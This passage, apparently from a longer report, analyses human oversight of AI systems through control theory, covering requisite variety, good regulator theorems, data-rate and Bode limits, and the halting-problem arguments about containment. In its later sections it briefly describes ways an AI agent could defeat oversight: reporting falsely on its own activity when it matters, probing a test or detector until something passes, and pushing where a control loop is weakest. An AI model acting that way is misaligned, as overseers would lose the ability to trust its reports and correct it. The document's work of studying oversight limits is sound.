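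In their version of the law, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam count two states of the environment separately only if the controller has to respond to them differently. A wall, for example, keeps out wind from every direction without a separate response for each. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives raindrops on a surface as an example of small disturbances that a large structure doesn't need to respond to, because their effects stay small.

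A tolerance band has a similar effect. In the tank example, 3 bits of uncertainty remain under the best possible control, but if the chemicals are safe anywhere within a band of 8 degrees, that uncertainty is harmless and the control is complete. The controller needs 16 settings if the band has to be 4 degrees wide, but only 4 if it can be 16 degrees wide.

A controller needs only enough responses to have an acceptable one for every disturbance that matters. Suppose a warehouse robot can develop 64 faults. For 60 of them, cutting the power is safe. For the other 4, cutting the power would drop a heavy load, so the robot has to lower the load first. Two emergency responses cover all 64 faults. If a more complicated robot has 6,400 possible faults that fall into the same two groups, two responses are still enough. However, the controller has to tell the groups apart, which may become harder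 with more faults.

Shutdown is the most useful response of this kind because it can cover disturbances that nobody has thought of. But an aircraft can't shut down in flight, and a society that depends on an AI system for its electricity may not be able to shut it down either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work well for AI agents, and that undoing the damage may be impossible when an agent's actions are irreversible. Shutdown covers these cases only if somebody uses it early enough. As Chin and colleagues note, a controller's variety also depends on whether its decision-making will use the power it has, so a shutdown button that nobody would dare to press adds very little.

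*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of regulator for a group of AI agents, because it acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper presents this as an application of the law, not a proof. That caution is right, because an audit might lead to a permanent restriction that covers a great deal of later behaviour. But an audit that has ended can't respond to new behaviour that the restriction doesn't cover.

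### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology". He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and that they may miss options when they design controllers.

The first part of this is correct, and Ashby would have agreed with much of it. He wrote that the law did not depend on experiment, because it is about which tables are possible. No experiment could show that 2 responses can turn 4 disturbances into one outcome when no column repeats an outcome. But only investigation can show whether a real furnace, company or AI system has a table like that. A writer who uses the law to argue that people must lose control of AI has to show that the disturbances AI creates require different responses, which the law doesn't establish.

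Dewhurst's worry about missed options is also reasonable. Someone who believes that only more variety can defeat variety may keep adding inspectors and rules when insulating the tank would be cheaper. Aulin's version of the law partly answers this objection because it includes a separate term for buffering. Dewhurst also accepts that requisite variety offers one strategy among others and may suit certain control problems.

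A tautology can still rule things out. If patients may arrive with five conditions that need five different drugs, and a hospital stocks only four of them, some patients will go without the right drug however good the doctors are. But a hospital that stocks all five may still give a patient the wrong one. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam make the same point about their own measures, which can prove that a system can't match its environment but can never prove that it does. The law can therefore support a claim that a particular kind of oversight must fail, if somebody has counted the responses it needs, but it can't show that oversight will succeed.

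Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, also relates the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. Disturbances correspond to the noise, and the controller to the correction channel.

### Does a controller need a model?

A controller also needs enough information about the system to choose which response to use. If that meant a complete model of the system, nothing could control a system more complex than itself. One of the best-known results in cybernetics, the *good regulator theorem*, appears to imply almost that. Conant and Ashby (1970) presented it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* and concluded that designers of controllers must make models.

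In the theorem's setup, the system is in some state S, the regulator gives a response R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

The proof shows that choosing between responses at random either makes the regulator worse or makes no difference. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome *x* and sometimes one that leads to outcome *y*, and that *x* is at least as likely overall as *y*. If the regulator always gave the response that leads to *x* in that state, the outcomes would be less spread out and their entropy would fall, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between responses that lead to the same outcome. The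 simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response in a given state, because choosing at random adds nothing.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post from 2024, works through an example with three equally likely states. A regulator chooses outcome 1 in two of them, and in the third it picks outcome 1 or 3 with equal probability. Outcome 1 then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses outcome 1, the entropy is zero.

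This is a correct result about randomness, but it has little to do with models in the usual sense. A regulator that gives the same response in every state also satisfies the theorem, since a constant is a function. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any maths paper he had seen. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that its definition of an internal model is broad enough to include systems that don't use one. He concludes that the theorem is not evidence that controllers need internal models.

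Critics have found other problems:

- The proof assumes that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, which few real controllers can.
- It covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this, and said that optimal regulators which are not models are unnecessarily complex.
- Low entropy isn't the same as a good outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* mentions a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which would count as good. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a regulator that does nothing and reliably leaves the streets full of garbage.

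Wentworth thinks the last problem is less serious than it looks, because one can choose which variable's entropy to minimise and define that variable so that low entropy means a good result. The commenter accepted that this would work, but still thought Conant and Ashby should have explained their choice.

### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth also proved a version in which the regulator does have to store a model. His regulator receives information in two rounds. It decides what to remember after the first round, and learns which problem it has to solve only in the second. Similarly, a nurse taking over a ward hears about the patients and writes a page of notes before finding out which patient needs help and with what.

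The regulator has to build a model if four conditions hold. It must make the best possible decisions, information must arrive in stages, and storing information must carry a penalty, so that the regulator keeps no more than it needs. Fourth, the possible second-round problems must vary enough that, whenever two sets of first-round information would justify different beliefs about the system, at least one problem has a different best solution under each. The regulator must then remember exactly what the first round revealed about the state of the system, and nothing else. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also extends the results, by allowing for random outcomes as well as imperfect observation.

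Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a simpler definition of success in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They specify a set of acceptable states for the controller and its environment together, such as all those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. A controller is a good regulator if this set contains a group of states that the pair never leaves once it is there. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its environment. The "belief" for each internal state of the controller is the list of environmental states that can occur with it while the pair stays in the group. These beliefs change consistently as the controller acts and senses.

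This covers every good regulator, but only because the model may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one at a time has beliefs that follow the evidence closely. Most controllers fall somewhere between the two. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

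None of these theorems shows that a controller must be as complex as the system it controls. Even in the original theorem, a regulator can group a million states of the system into two cases and give one response to each case. The good regulator theorem therefore does not support Landry's argument that machinery would need a model more complex than any it could hold.

Wentworth's version suggests that supervising a general-purpose AI takes more knowledge than running a thermostat. A thermostat's task is the same every day, while people who supervise such an AI don't know whether the next problem will involve medicine, finance or computer security, so they have to keep information that might matter for any of these. But his theorem is about the best possible decisions, and a supervisor who only has to keep outcomes acceptable may need less information.

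### Four ways supervision could go

Suppose a team of people supervises an AI system that is completely honest and recognises every potential problem. When it is unsure what they want, it asks them. The team can answer 200 questions a day, and at first the system asks 50. As the system becomes larger and more complex, four things could happen.

If the number of questions doubles every year, it reaches the team's limit after two years. After five years there are 1,600 a day, and the team can answer only one in eight. People would then be losing control of the system even though it aims to keep them in control. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that even where effective oversight remains possible, it can be expensive and can remove much of the reason for using agents.

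The team could instead grow with the questions. Some people who expect this to be necessary imagine enhancing human brains, but hiring also works for a while. If the number of questions doubles every year, the team's capacity would have to double too, because Ashby's law requires equal growth when every question needs its own answer. If each person's capacity stayed the same, a team of ten would need 320 people after five years, and they would also have to avoid contradicting one another.

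A third possibility is that the number of questions that need a person stays about the same while the system grows. This is unlikely to happen by chance, but designers can help bring it about. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another. The software holds back an action that needs human authority, along with anything that depends on it, and lets the rest continue. Because oversight then causes less delay, companies are also less tempted to cut it back. General rules also help. If people decide once that no agent may delete customer records without a backup, they can avoid thousands of future questions.

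But if the system takes ten times as many actions, the share it sends to people has to fall to a tenth to keep their workload constant. Somebody or something has to decide which actions to send. In the imagined case this is easy, because the AI is honest and never overlooks a problem. A real system may misjudge an action as routine, and the people who could have stopped it will never see it.

Finally, people might need to tell the system only a limited amount. Once it understood what they wanted, it could handle new situations without asking. In terms of Aulin's formula, the system's own judgement would act as buffering, absorbing disturbances before they reached the supervisors. A fairly short description of what people want might be enough if the system's concepts are similar to theirs. If the concepts are very different, the description might need about as much information as a detailed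 simulation of a human brain, and the system might end up consulting simulated people about its major decisions. In either case, the real people might later change their minds, so they would still need a way to correct the system.

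## How much a controller must measure, and how fast it must act

People who can correct an AI system still have to notice in time that something is wrong. Ashby's law covers how many responses a controller needs, but not how fast it must respond. Physicists and engineers have since worked out how much a controller has to measure and how quickly it has to react. In most of their results, these requirements depend on the system's *instability*, the tendency of small deviations to grow by themselves, rather than on its power or intelligence.

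### What a measurement is worth

A hand brake slows a car whether or not anybody is watching the speedometer. Engineers call this *open-loop* control, because the controller acts without looking at the system. In feedback, or closed-loop control, the action depends on a measurement. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller can gain by looking. If ΔH is the uncertainty that it removes from the system, in bits, then

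ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

Here ΔH(open) is the most uncertainty the controller could remove without measuring the system, and I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits its measurement provides about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a switch is on or off with equal probability, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it without looking leaves the odds unchanged. A controller that looks first gains one bit and can make sure the switch ends up off. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the measurement provides only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

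The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Each reading narrows down the possible states and triggers one action. The controller takes that same action for every state that fits the reading, so the action can't remove more entropy than ΔH(open), the most that open-loop control can remove. Any further reduction must come from the information in the reading.

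Sometimes a controller doesn't need to measure anything. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, so ΔH(open), the entropy reduction possible without measurement, is already large enough. When a controller does measure, repeated measurements may add little. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that only new information lowers a system's entropy, so a series of correlated measurements can achieve less than the same number of independent ones. For example, ten reviewers who all read the same summary of an AI agent's work may together know little more than one of them would alone.

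The bound is about uncertainty, or entropy. Touchette and Lloyd treat low entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient, because a switch that always ends up in the wrong position has zero entropy.

They also tested the bound on a chaotic system, the logistic map, in which tiny differences tend to grow from step to step. At one setting, these differences grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. The controller used a sensor with limited resolution and made small adjustments to hold the system near a chosen point. Under the bound, it can't hold the system within a band narrower than 1.5 times the smallest interval the sensor can distinguish. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to this limit but never did better.

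### Keeping up with a growing error

The factor of 1.5 illustrates a more general rule, the *data-rate theorem*. Suppose that a controller knows a deviation only to within an interval of width w. During one step the deviation grows by a factor λ, and the interval stretches to λw. The controller can push the system back towards the target, but that only moves the interval and doesn't make it any narrower. Only information can do that. With R bits, the controller can learn which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains the deviation, so the new width is

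λw / 2^R

The interval shrinks only if 2^R is greater than λ, which means that R must be greater than log₂ λ.

| Growth of a deviation per step | Bits needed per step, on average | Different messages needed if every step carries one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 0.14 | 2 |
| 50% | more than 0.58 | 2 |
| doubles | more than 1 | 3 |
| tenfold | more than 3.3 | 11 |

A controller can work with less than one bit per step if it measures less often. A deviation that grows by 10% per step grows by 95% in seven steps. One bit every seven steps is enough, because it halves the interval containing the deviation, which more than offsets that growth. One bit every eight steps is too little, because the deviation more than doubles in that time.

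The last column comes from *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018). The paper proves that if a controller receives one message from a fixed list at every step, the shortest list that lets it stabilise the system has a length of λ, rounded down, plus one. So a single bit per step, such as "too far left" or "too far right", is enough to stabilise any system whose deviations grow by less than a factor of two per step. But control gets looser as the growth approaches doubling. If outside pushes move the system by at most 1 unit per step, the one-bit controller can keep it within about 2.2 units of the target when deviations grow by 10% per step, but only within 20 units when they grow by 90%.

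When a system can deviate in several independent ways, the requirements add up. Tatikonda and Mitter, and Nair and Evans, proved general versions of the theorem in 2004, which *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews. The channel to the controller must carry more bits per step than

log₂ λ₁ + log₂ λ₂ + …

where the sum includes only the deviations that grow. If one deviation doubles each step, another grows by half and a third shrinks, the controller needs more than 1.58 bits, and the third costs nothing.

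This formula does not include the strength of the controlled system. If the deviations of a toy boat and an oil tanker both double between corrections, the controller of each needs just over one bit of information per correction. A system could become a thousand times more capable without its controller needing more information, as long as its deviations grew no faster. The exponent in the earlier model would then be zero. But if deviations went from doubling to quadrupling between corrections, the controller would need just over two bits per correction instead of just over one.

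These figures assume that every message arrives intact. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* deals with noisy channels, where a controller may have enough capacity on average and still suffer rare, very large deviations. Suppose the channel loses one message in ten at random. If deviations double each step, it takes ten losses in a row for a deviation to grow about a thousandfold, and the chance that ten given messages all fail is one in ten billion. If deviations grow tenfold each step, three losses are enough, and the chance is one in a thousand, however many bits each message carries.

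A controller may also need more information to control a system accurately than to keep it stable. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) proved that a controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the controller were switched off. One of their examples is a bit that flips at random, say once a second on average. Deviations don't grow in this system, so the data-rate theorem's minimum is zero. But by the paper's formula, a controller needs at least 0.5 bits a second to keep the bit in the right state 70% of the time, 2.5 bits for 90% and 6.5 bits for 99%. If the bit flips twice as often, all three figures double.

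Modest goals can require very little information, however. Leighton and colleagues cite estimates that bacteria steer by chemical gradients using roughly a hundredth of a bit of information per second.

### Bode's integral and the X-29

The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable at some speeds that a small change in pitch would have grown about 400-fold in a second if uncorrected. By the data-rate theorem, a controller could stabilise such a system with a little under 9 bits of information a second, or about one typed character. The designers still came close to failing, for a reason other than a shortage of information.

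Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, the text of a lecture from 1989, explains what went wrong. Feedback weakens some disturbances and strengthens others. The *sensitivity* s of a control loop at a given frequency is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without. If s is 0.1, the loop removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and if s is 2, the loop doubles it. The engineer Hendrik Bode gave his name to a law that fixes the total over all frequencies ω:

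∫ ln s(ω) dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates)

A deviation with growth rate p grows as e^(pt). For a stable system the right side is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies comes with equal amplification at others. For an unstable system the right side is positive, so amplification exceeds reduction under any design. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

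Hardware behaves predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the *available bandwidth*, and all the dirt has to fit below it. Without that limit, the designer could spread the dirt over an endless range of high frequencies, so thinly that it would have no noticeable effect. The X-29's sensors were good up to about 120 radians per second and its hydraulics up to about 70, but the fuselage began to bend at 40, and the computers couldn't handle signals much faster than that.

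Stein assumed that the controller should suppress slow disturbances, up to a frequency Ω₁, and spread the amplification evenly from there to the available bandwidth Ω. The integral then gives the smallest possible peak sensitivity:

ln s = (πp + Ω₁) / Ω

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ω = 40, s comes to about 1.7, close to Stein's figure of 1.75. Any controller for this aircraft would therefore have made some disturbances about 75% worse. The best design could tolerate an extra lag of 35 degrees, about a tenth of a cycle, before becoming unstable, while military standards required 45. Several teams looked for an acceptable controller, but none found one. The X-29 flew only because it received an exemption. It then completed 374 test flights without incident.

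Here the controller does have to keep pace with the instability. If the growth rate p doubles, the available bandwidth must nearly double too, or the amplification gets worse. With half the bandwidth, the X-29's amplification figure would have been about 3. Stein's rule of thumb is that the bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, and the X-29's was less than seven times.

A more complicated controller would not have helped. Caltech's *Lecture info theory* gives a version of Bode's law for linear systems with a common type of random disturbance, and it holds for any controller that responds only to what has already happened, however complicated its rules. The notes also connect the law to the data-rate theorem. Keeping the system stable uses up part of the information that reaches the controller, and only the rest is available for suppressing disturbances.

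### When the controls reach their limits

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, was only about half as unstable as the X-29, but a prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 and another Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. In the first crash, the controller commanded the control surfaces to move faster than they could, so its corrections came late and amplified the oscillation they were meant to stop. No part seems to have broken. Saab redesigned the control laws after each crash. The second redesign worked, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

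Stein draws from this the general lesson that a controller with limited force or speed can stabilise an unstable system only against deviations below a certain size. If a deviation grows by 10% per step and the controller can remove at most 1 unit per step, it can recover only from deviations below 10 units, because larger ones grow by more than 1 unit per step. If deviations double each step, the limit falls to 1 unit.

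How much force the controller can apply also matters, although the data-rate theorem leaves it out. If a more capable system can produce deviations ten times as large, the controller needs ten times the force to recover from them, even if they grow no faster. There may also be little warning near the limit. In Stein's simulations of the X-29 with limited control speed, the aircraft followed small commands, but a slightly larger one sent it out of control.

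### A broomstick and a pencil

Most people can balance a broomstick on one hand, but nobody can balance a pencil that way. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain the difference by reaction time. A shorter stick falls faster, with a growth rate p of roughly √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is two thirds of the stick's length. If the person reacts after a delay τ, the loop amplifies errors in what the person sees by at least

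e^(pτ)

at some frequency. This is also the factor by which a small tilt grows during the delay. People take about 0.3 seconds to react to what they see. For a broomstick 1.5 metres long, the factor is then 2.6, and for an 18-centimetre pencil it is 15. A controller that reacted in 0.1 seconds would find the pencil about as easy as a person finds the broomstick.

The weight of the stick hardly affects how hard it is to balance. According to Leong and Doyle, a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, though it is much more tiring to hold up.

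Where the person looks matters greatly. If someone balancing the broomstick wears a cap that hides the upper part and watches a point half a metre above the hand, the factor rises from 2.6 to about 15 by Leong and Doyle's formula. Changing only the point of measurement, with the same stick and delay, makes the broomstick as difficult to balance as the pencil.

A slow controller therefore risks losing control only if deviations grow a lot while it waits. Aguirre's slow chief executive, for example, can safely sleep through 17 days of company time if the company's mistakes tend to stay small.

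### Which of these limits apply to AI

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for companies that use AI agents, applies information theory to human oversight directly. It requires that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(O) is the capacity for oversight, H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about that behaviour which remains for the overseer. Agents' variety grows with their number and their tools while people's stays the same, and the paper concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically".

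This doesn't follow, because the inequality is always true. Its right side is the mutual information between the agents and the overseer, which can never exceed H(O). Even a sleeping overseer satisfies it, because both sides are then zero. It is more useful to compare what the overseer learns with how fast harmful deviations grow. Writing ten times as much harmless code doesn't make those deviations grow faster, but making mistakes that later work builds on probably does. To apply the data-rate theorem to an AI system, someone would have to define such deviations and measure their growth, which is much harder than timing a falling stick.

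If the growth turned out to be slow, overseers could manage with very little information, as long as it was the right kind. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who supervise software agents mostly skim. They use the agent's plan to follow what it is doing, and they take passing tests as a sign that the code is correct. A test result is only one bit, but that may be enough if the test is well chosen. The danger is that the tests measure the wrong thing, as when someone balancing a broomstick watches the bottom of it.

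The theorems also make assumptions that AI systems don't meet. One is linearity, which means roughly that doubling a deviation doubles its effects without otherwise changing them. Touchette and Lloyd's bound and the one proved by Leighton and colleagues don't need this assumption. The data-rate theorem also holds for nonlinear systems close to a point of balance. But *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that for such systems, holding a state near a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. A company might therefore show that its overseers reliably correct small departures from what it wants without knowing whether they can correct large ones.

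The basic data-rate theorem also assumes that the controller knows the growth factor. Suppose a deviation lies between 1 and 1.2 units. If it is certain to double, it will lie between 2 and 2.4, an interval of 0.4. If the controller knows only that the factor is between 1.5 and 2.5, the deviation could end up anywhere from 1.5 to 3, an interval nearly four times as wide, so the controller needs more information. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) works out how much more, and gives a way of encoding measurements that limits the increase. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits can be enough to stabilise even a system that grows unpredictably.

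A system that resists control is a more serious problem, though the theory can handle some resistance. When deviations grow by 90% a step, the one-bit controller described by Kostina and colleagues keeps them within 20 units for any sequence of pushes of up to 1 unit each, even if an opponent chooses them. An opponent might also find the frequencies at which a control loop amplifies disturbances and push at those every time, whereas a gust of wind hits the X-29's worst frequency only by chance.

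Tampering with the measurements does the most damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that developers let agents decide how to report their own activity, so the overseer's measurements come from the system being controlled. If an agent reports that all is well whatever happens, the report contains no information, and by Touchette and Lloyd's bound the overseer can do no better than one who never looks. Even reports that are highly informative on average aren't reassuring, because an agent could report honestly 99 times and lie the one time it matters.

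The guarantees depend on these assumptions more than the limits do. Meeting the data-rate requirement is enough to ensure stability in a simple linear system, but for an AI system it would be at best a minimum, and an overseer could exceed it and still lose control. However, the results don't show that control must fail as AI becomes more capable. That would require showing that greater capability makes harmful deviations grow too fast or become too large for the controller's speed and power. Capability might have the opposite effect in a system that catches its own mistakes.

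Some harm is complete in a single step rather than growing over time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval after it has done something irreversible, the request is only a notification. The controller therefore has to act before the system does, by limiting what the system can do without permission. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend bounded permissions and automated checks, so that people can concentrate on actions with serious consequences instead of reviewing every one.

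The X-29 worked in a similar way. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick, and no pilot could have kept that up. Computers corrected its flight up to 80 times a second, while the pilot decided where to go. This let a slow controller direct a system too fast for it, but the pilot's life depended on the computers. The aircraft therefore carried three digital control channels and three analogue backups with simpler control laws, because identical channels share any design mistake. Fast automated overseers could do the same job for people supervising AI, but overseers built from one model may all miss the same things.

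## When one system can predict another

A controller that is too slow to correct a problem can sometimes prevent it, as power station operators do when they get the boiler ready before demand rises. To do the same with an AI system, someone has to predict what it will do, or at least what the results will be. Prediction also provides the strongest support for the inequality, because for one kind of prediction the controller provably needs more computing time than the system it predicts.

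### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor could correctly predict whether any program will answer yes or no. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and gives the opposite of the predicted answer. The prediction would be wrong, so no predictor can be right about every program that is able to run it.

The predictor can still succeed if the program doesn't have time to run it. Suppose the program must answer within a million steps, a missing answer counts as no, and the predictor needs two million steps. The program then runs out of time before it has a prediction to contradict, so its answer is no, and the predictor can use its extra steps to work this out. If the program's limit rises to three million steps, it can contradict the predictor again. To stay reliable, the predictor must always have more steps than the program, so here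 the inequality holds.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, extends this to all "deciders" at once, meaning anything, from a computer to a dog, that has to reach a yes-or-no decision within a time limit T. Imagine a table with a row for every decider and a column for every problem:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
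| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

The diagonal entries are yes, no, yes, and reversing them gives no, yes, no. The reversed list differs from decider 1's row at problem 1, from decider 2's row at problem 2, and so on, so no decider with time limit T produces it. But anyone who could work out every entry within T could also produce the reversed list within T. Working out the entries must therefore sometimes take longer than T.

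This is an application of the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The extra time doesn't have to be large. Lloyd mentions a method that takes about T² steps, but a later improvement reduces this to about T × log T, ignoring a constant factor. If T is a million steps, that is about 20 million. If the deciders then get a million times as many steps, the predictor needs about two million times as many. In the earlier model, this puts the exponent *a* only slightly above 1.

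Lloyd also concludes that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. The proof doesn't support this, because it shows only that a method that works for every decider must be slow for some decisions. A program that counts to a billion and then always answers no is easy to predict, because one can skip the counting.

A program can defeat its predictor without being cleverer than it. If a tax office uses software to pick out dishonest returns, a cheat who gets hold of a copy can try out false returns until one passes, without understanding how the software works. The cheat needs only access, enough time and a motive. The tax office can prevent this by keeping its software secret. AI developers can protect their tests in the same way, provided the AI system can't work out for itself what the tests are.

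Without secrecy, the outcome depends on computing resources. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes a game between predictors, which try to guess the next symbol in a sequence, and evaders, which try to produce a different one. For any limit on computing time, some predictor can learn to predict every evader within the limit, and some evader can learn to evade every predictor within it. Hibbard therefore calls the game an arms race in computational resources.

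A predictor can also stay outside the system it predicts. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish between predictors outside and inside a universe where the past fixes the future. An outside predictor could in principle foresee everything in that universe, but this doesn't follow for an inside one, because its predictions can affect what happens. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* argues that determinism alone doesn't prevent a machine from acting against the predictions it receives. Nobody can observe the universe from outside, but a developer can come close to being an outside observer of an AI system by running it in a sealed simulation and never showing it the predictions.

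### Two predictors facing each other

The physicist David Wolpert studied what happens when two systems predict each other. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) defines an *inference device* as anything that somebody can set up to answer a yes-or-no question, whether by predicting, observing or remembering. One device infers another if it has a setting that always correctly answers "Is the other device's answer yes?" and a setting that always correctly answers "Is the other device's answer no?"

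Wolpert proves that two devices can't infer each other if every setting of one is compatible with every setting of the other. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a device with a lamp that lights up for yes. If each device can infer the other, Anna's has a setting in which her lamp is on exactly when Ben's is on, and Ben's has a setting in which his lamp is on exactly when Anna's is off. Because all settings are compatible, Anna and Ben can choose these two at the same time. The lamps would then have to both match and differ, which is impossible, so at least one device must lack the setting it needs.

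This result doesn't depend on the devices' computing power or physics, and would hold even for machines that could solve problems no computer can solve. It also means that two such devices can't control each other, because Wolpert counts a device as controlling something only if it knows what it has brought about. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates a related result about *strong inference*, in which one device can work out what another would conclude from any setting. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their settings are not independent.

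Two systems can each predict the other imperfectly. Wolpert works out a case in which each device has two equally likely settings, chosen independently. Each device can then be right 75% of the time on average, by always answering one question correctly and guessing at the other. But if one device is always right, then by the same arithmetic the other can be right at most half the time on average.

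For people and an AI system, this means that at most one can perfectly predict the other. The theorem doesn't determine which one, and it doesn't require the predictor to be more capable. Wolpert shows that a device can even infer an exact copy of itself, as long as the copy doesn't infer it in return.

### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar contradiction to argue that nobody can write a general safety test for AI. It starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

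No test can tell, for every program, whether it will hurt people, because such a test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any program T, we could write a second program, HaltHarm, that first runs T and then hurts people. HaltHarm does harm only if T eventually stops, so testing HaltHarm for harm would reveal whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so judging what it will do would mean judging every program it might run.

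Jaime Sevilla and John Burden wrote *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge. They point out that developers need to predict only the program they are building. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers could also design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

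This reply is right about the logic. A safety test can also be useful without giving a correct answer for every program. It could approve only the programs it can show to be harmless and reject all the others. The halting problem doesn't rule out such a test, but it does mean that the test will always reject some harmless programs. A computer can also check whether a program will do harm within a fixed limit, such as a million steps, by running a copy that has no contact with the world, provided it can simulate how the world would respond. The difficulty is then how much computation this takes, as in Lloyd's theorem.

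Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to illustrate the difficulty. These are very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At the time, the best machine found with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, which had been open for decades, with a computer-checked proof, even though no method can do this for machines of every size.

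Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a more technical objection. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program outputs for each input, but safety may also depend on how the program produces that output. For example, a machine might write a secret in its memory, where anyone watching could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a test for containment is possible. He argues that intelligence also depends on more than output, since few people would have been impressed by ChatGPT if every reply had taken a year. This objection weakens a further claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that no general test could recognise a superintelligence, because that claim relies on Rice's theorem. It affects their main result less, since they prove that directly with HaltHarm.

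The two sides disagree less about practice than the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. Sevilla and Burden accept that a program can be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice. Haider, who repeats the halting argument, recommends devoting fewer resources to perfect containment and more to detecting and limiting unexpected behaviour.

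### The self-prediction argument

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the halting problem leaves room for tests of particular systems. They argue that no such test could work for a highly intelligent one, for a different reason. By a *safety-prediction algorithm* they mean a method for predicting whether the outcomes of running an AI system will stay within a chosen set, such as those in which humanity survives. Their argument is short:

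1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty those deliberations that affect how likely it is to cause an outcome outside the set.
3. Therefore no such algorithm can exist.

Premise 2 depends on three further claims: that the algorithm predicts the relevant deliberations, that it is simpler than the system, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could use any procedure sufficiently simpler than itself.

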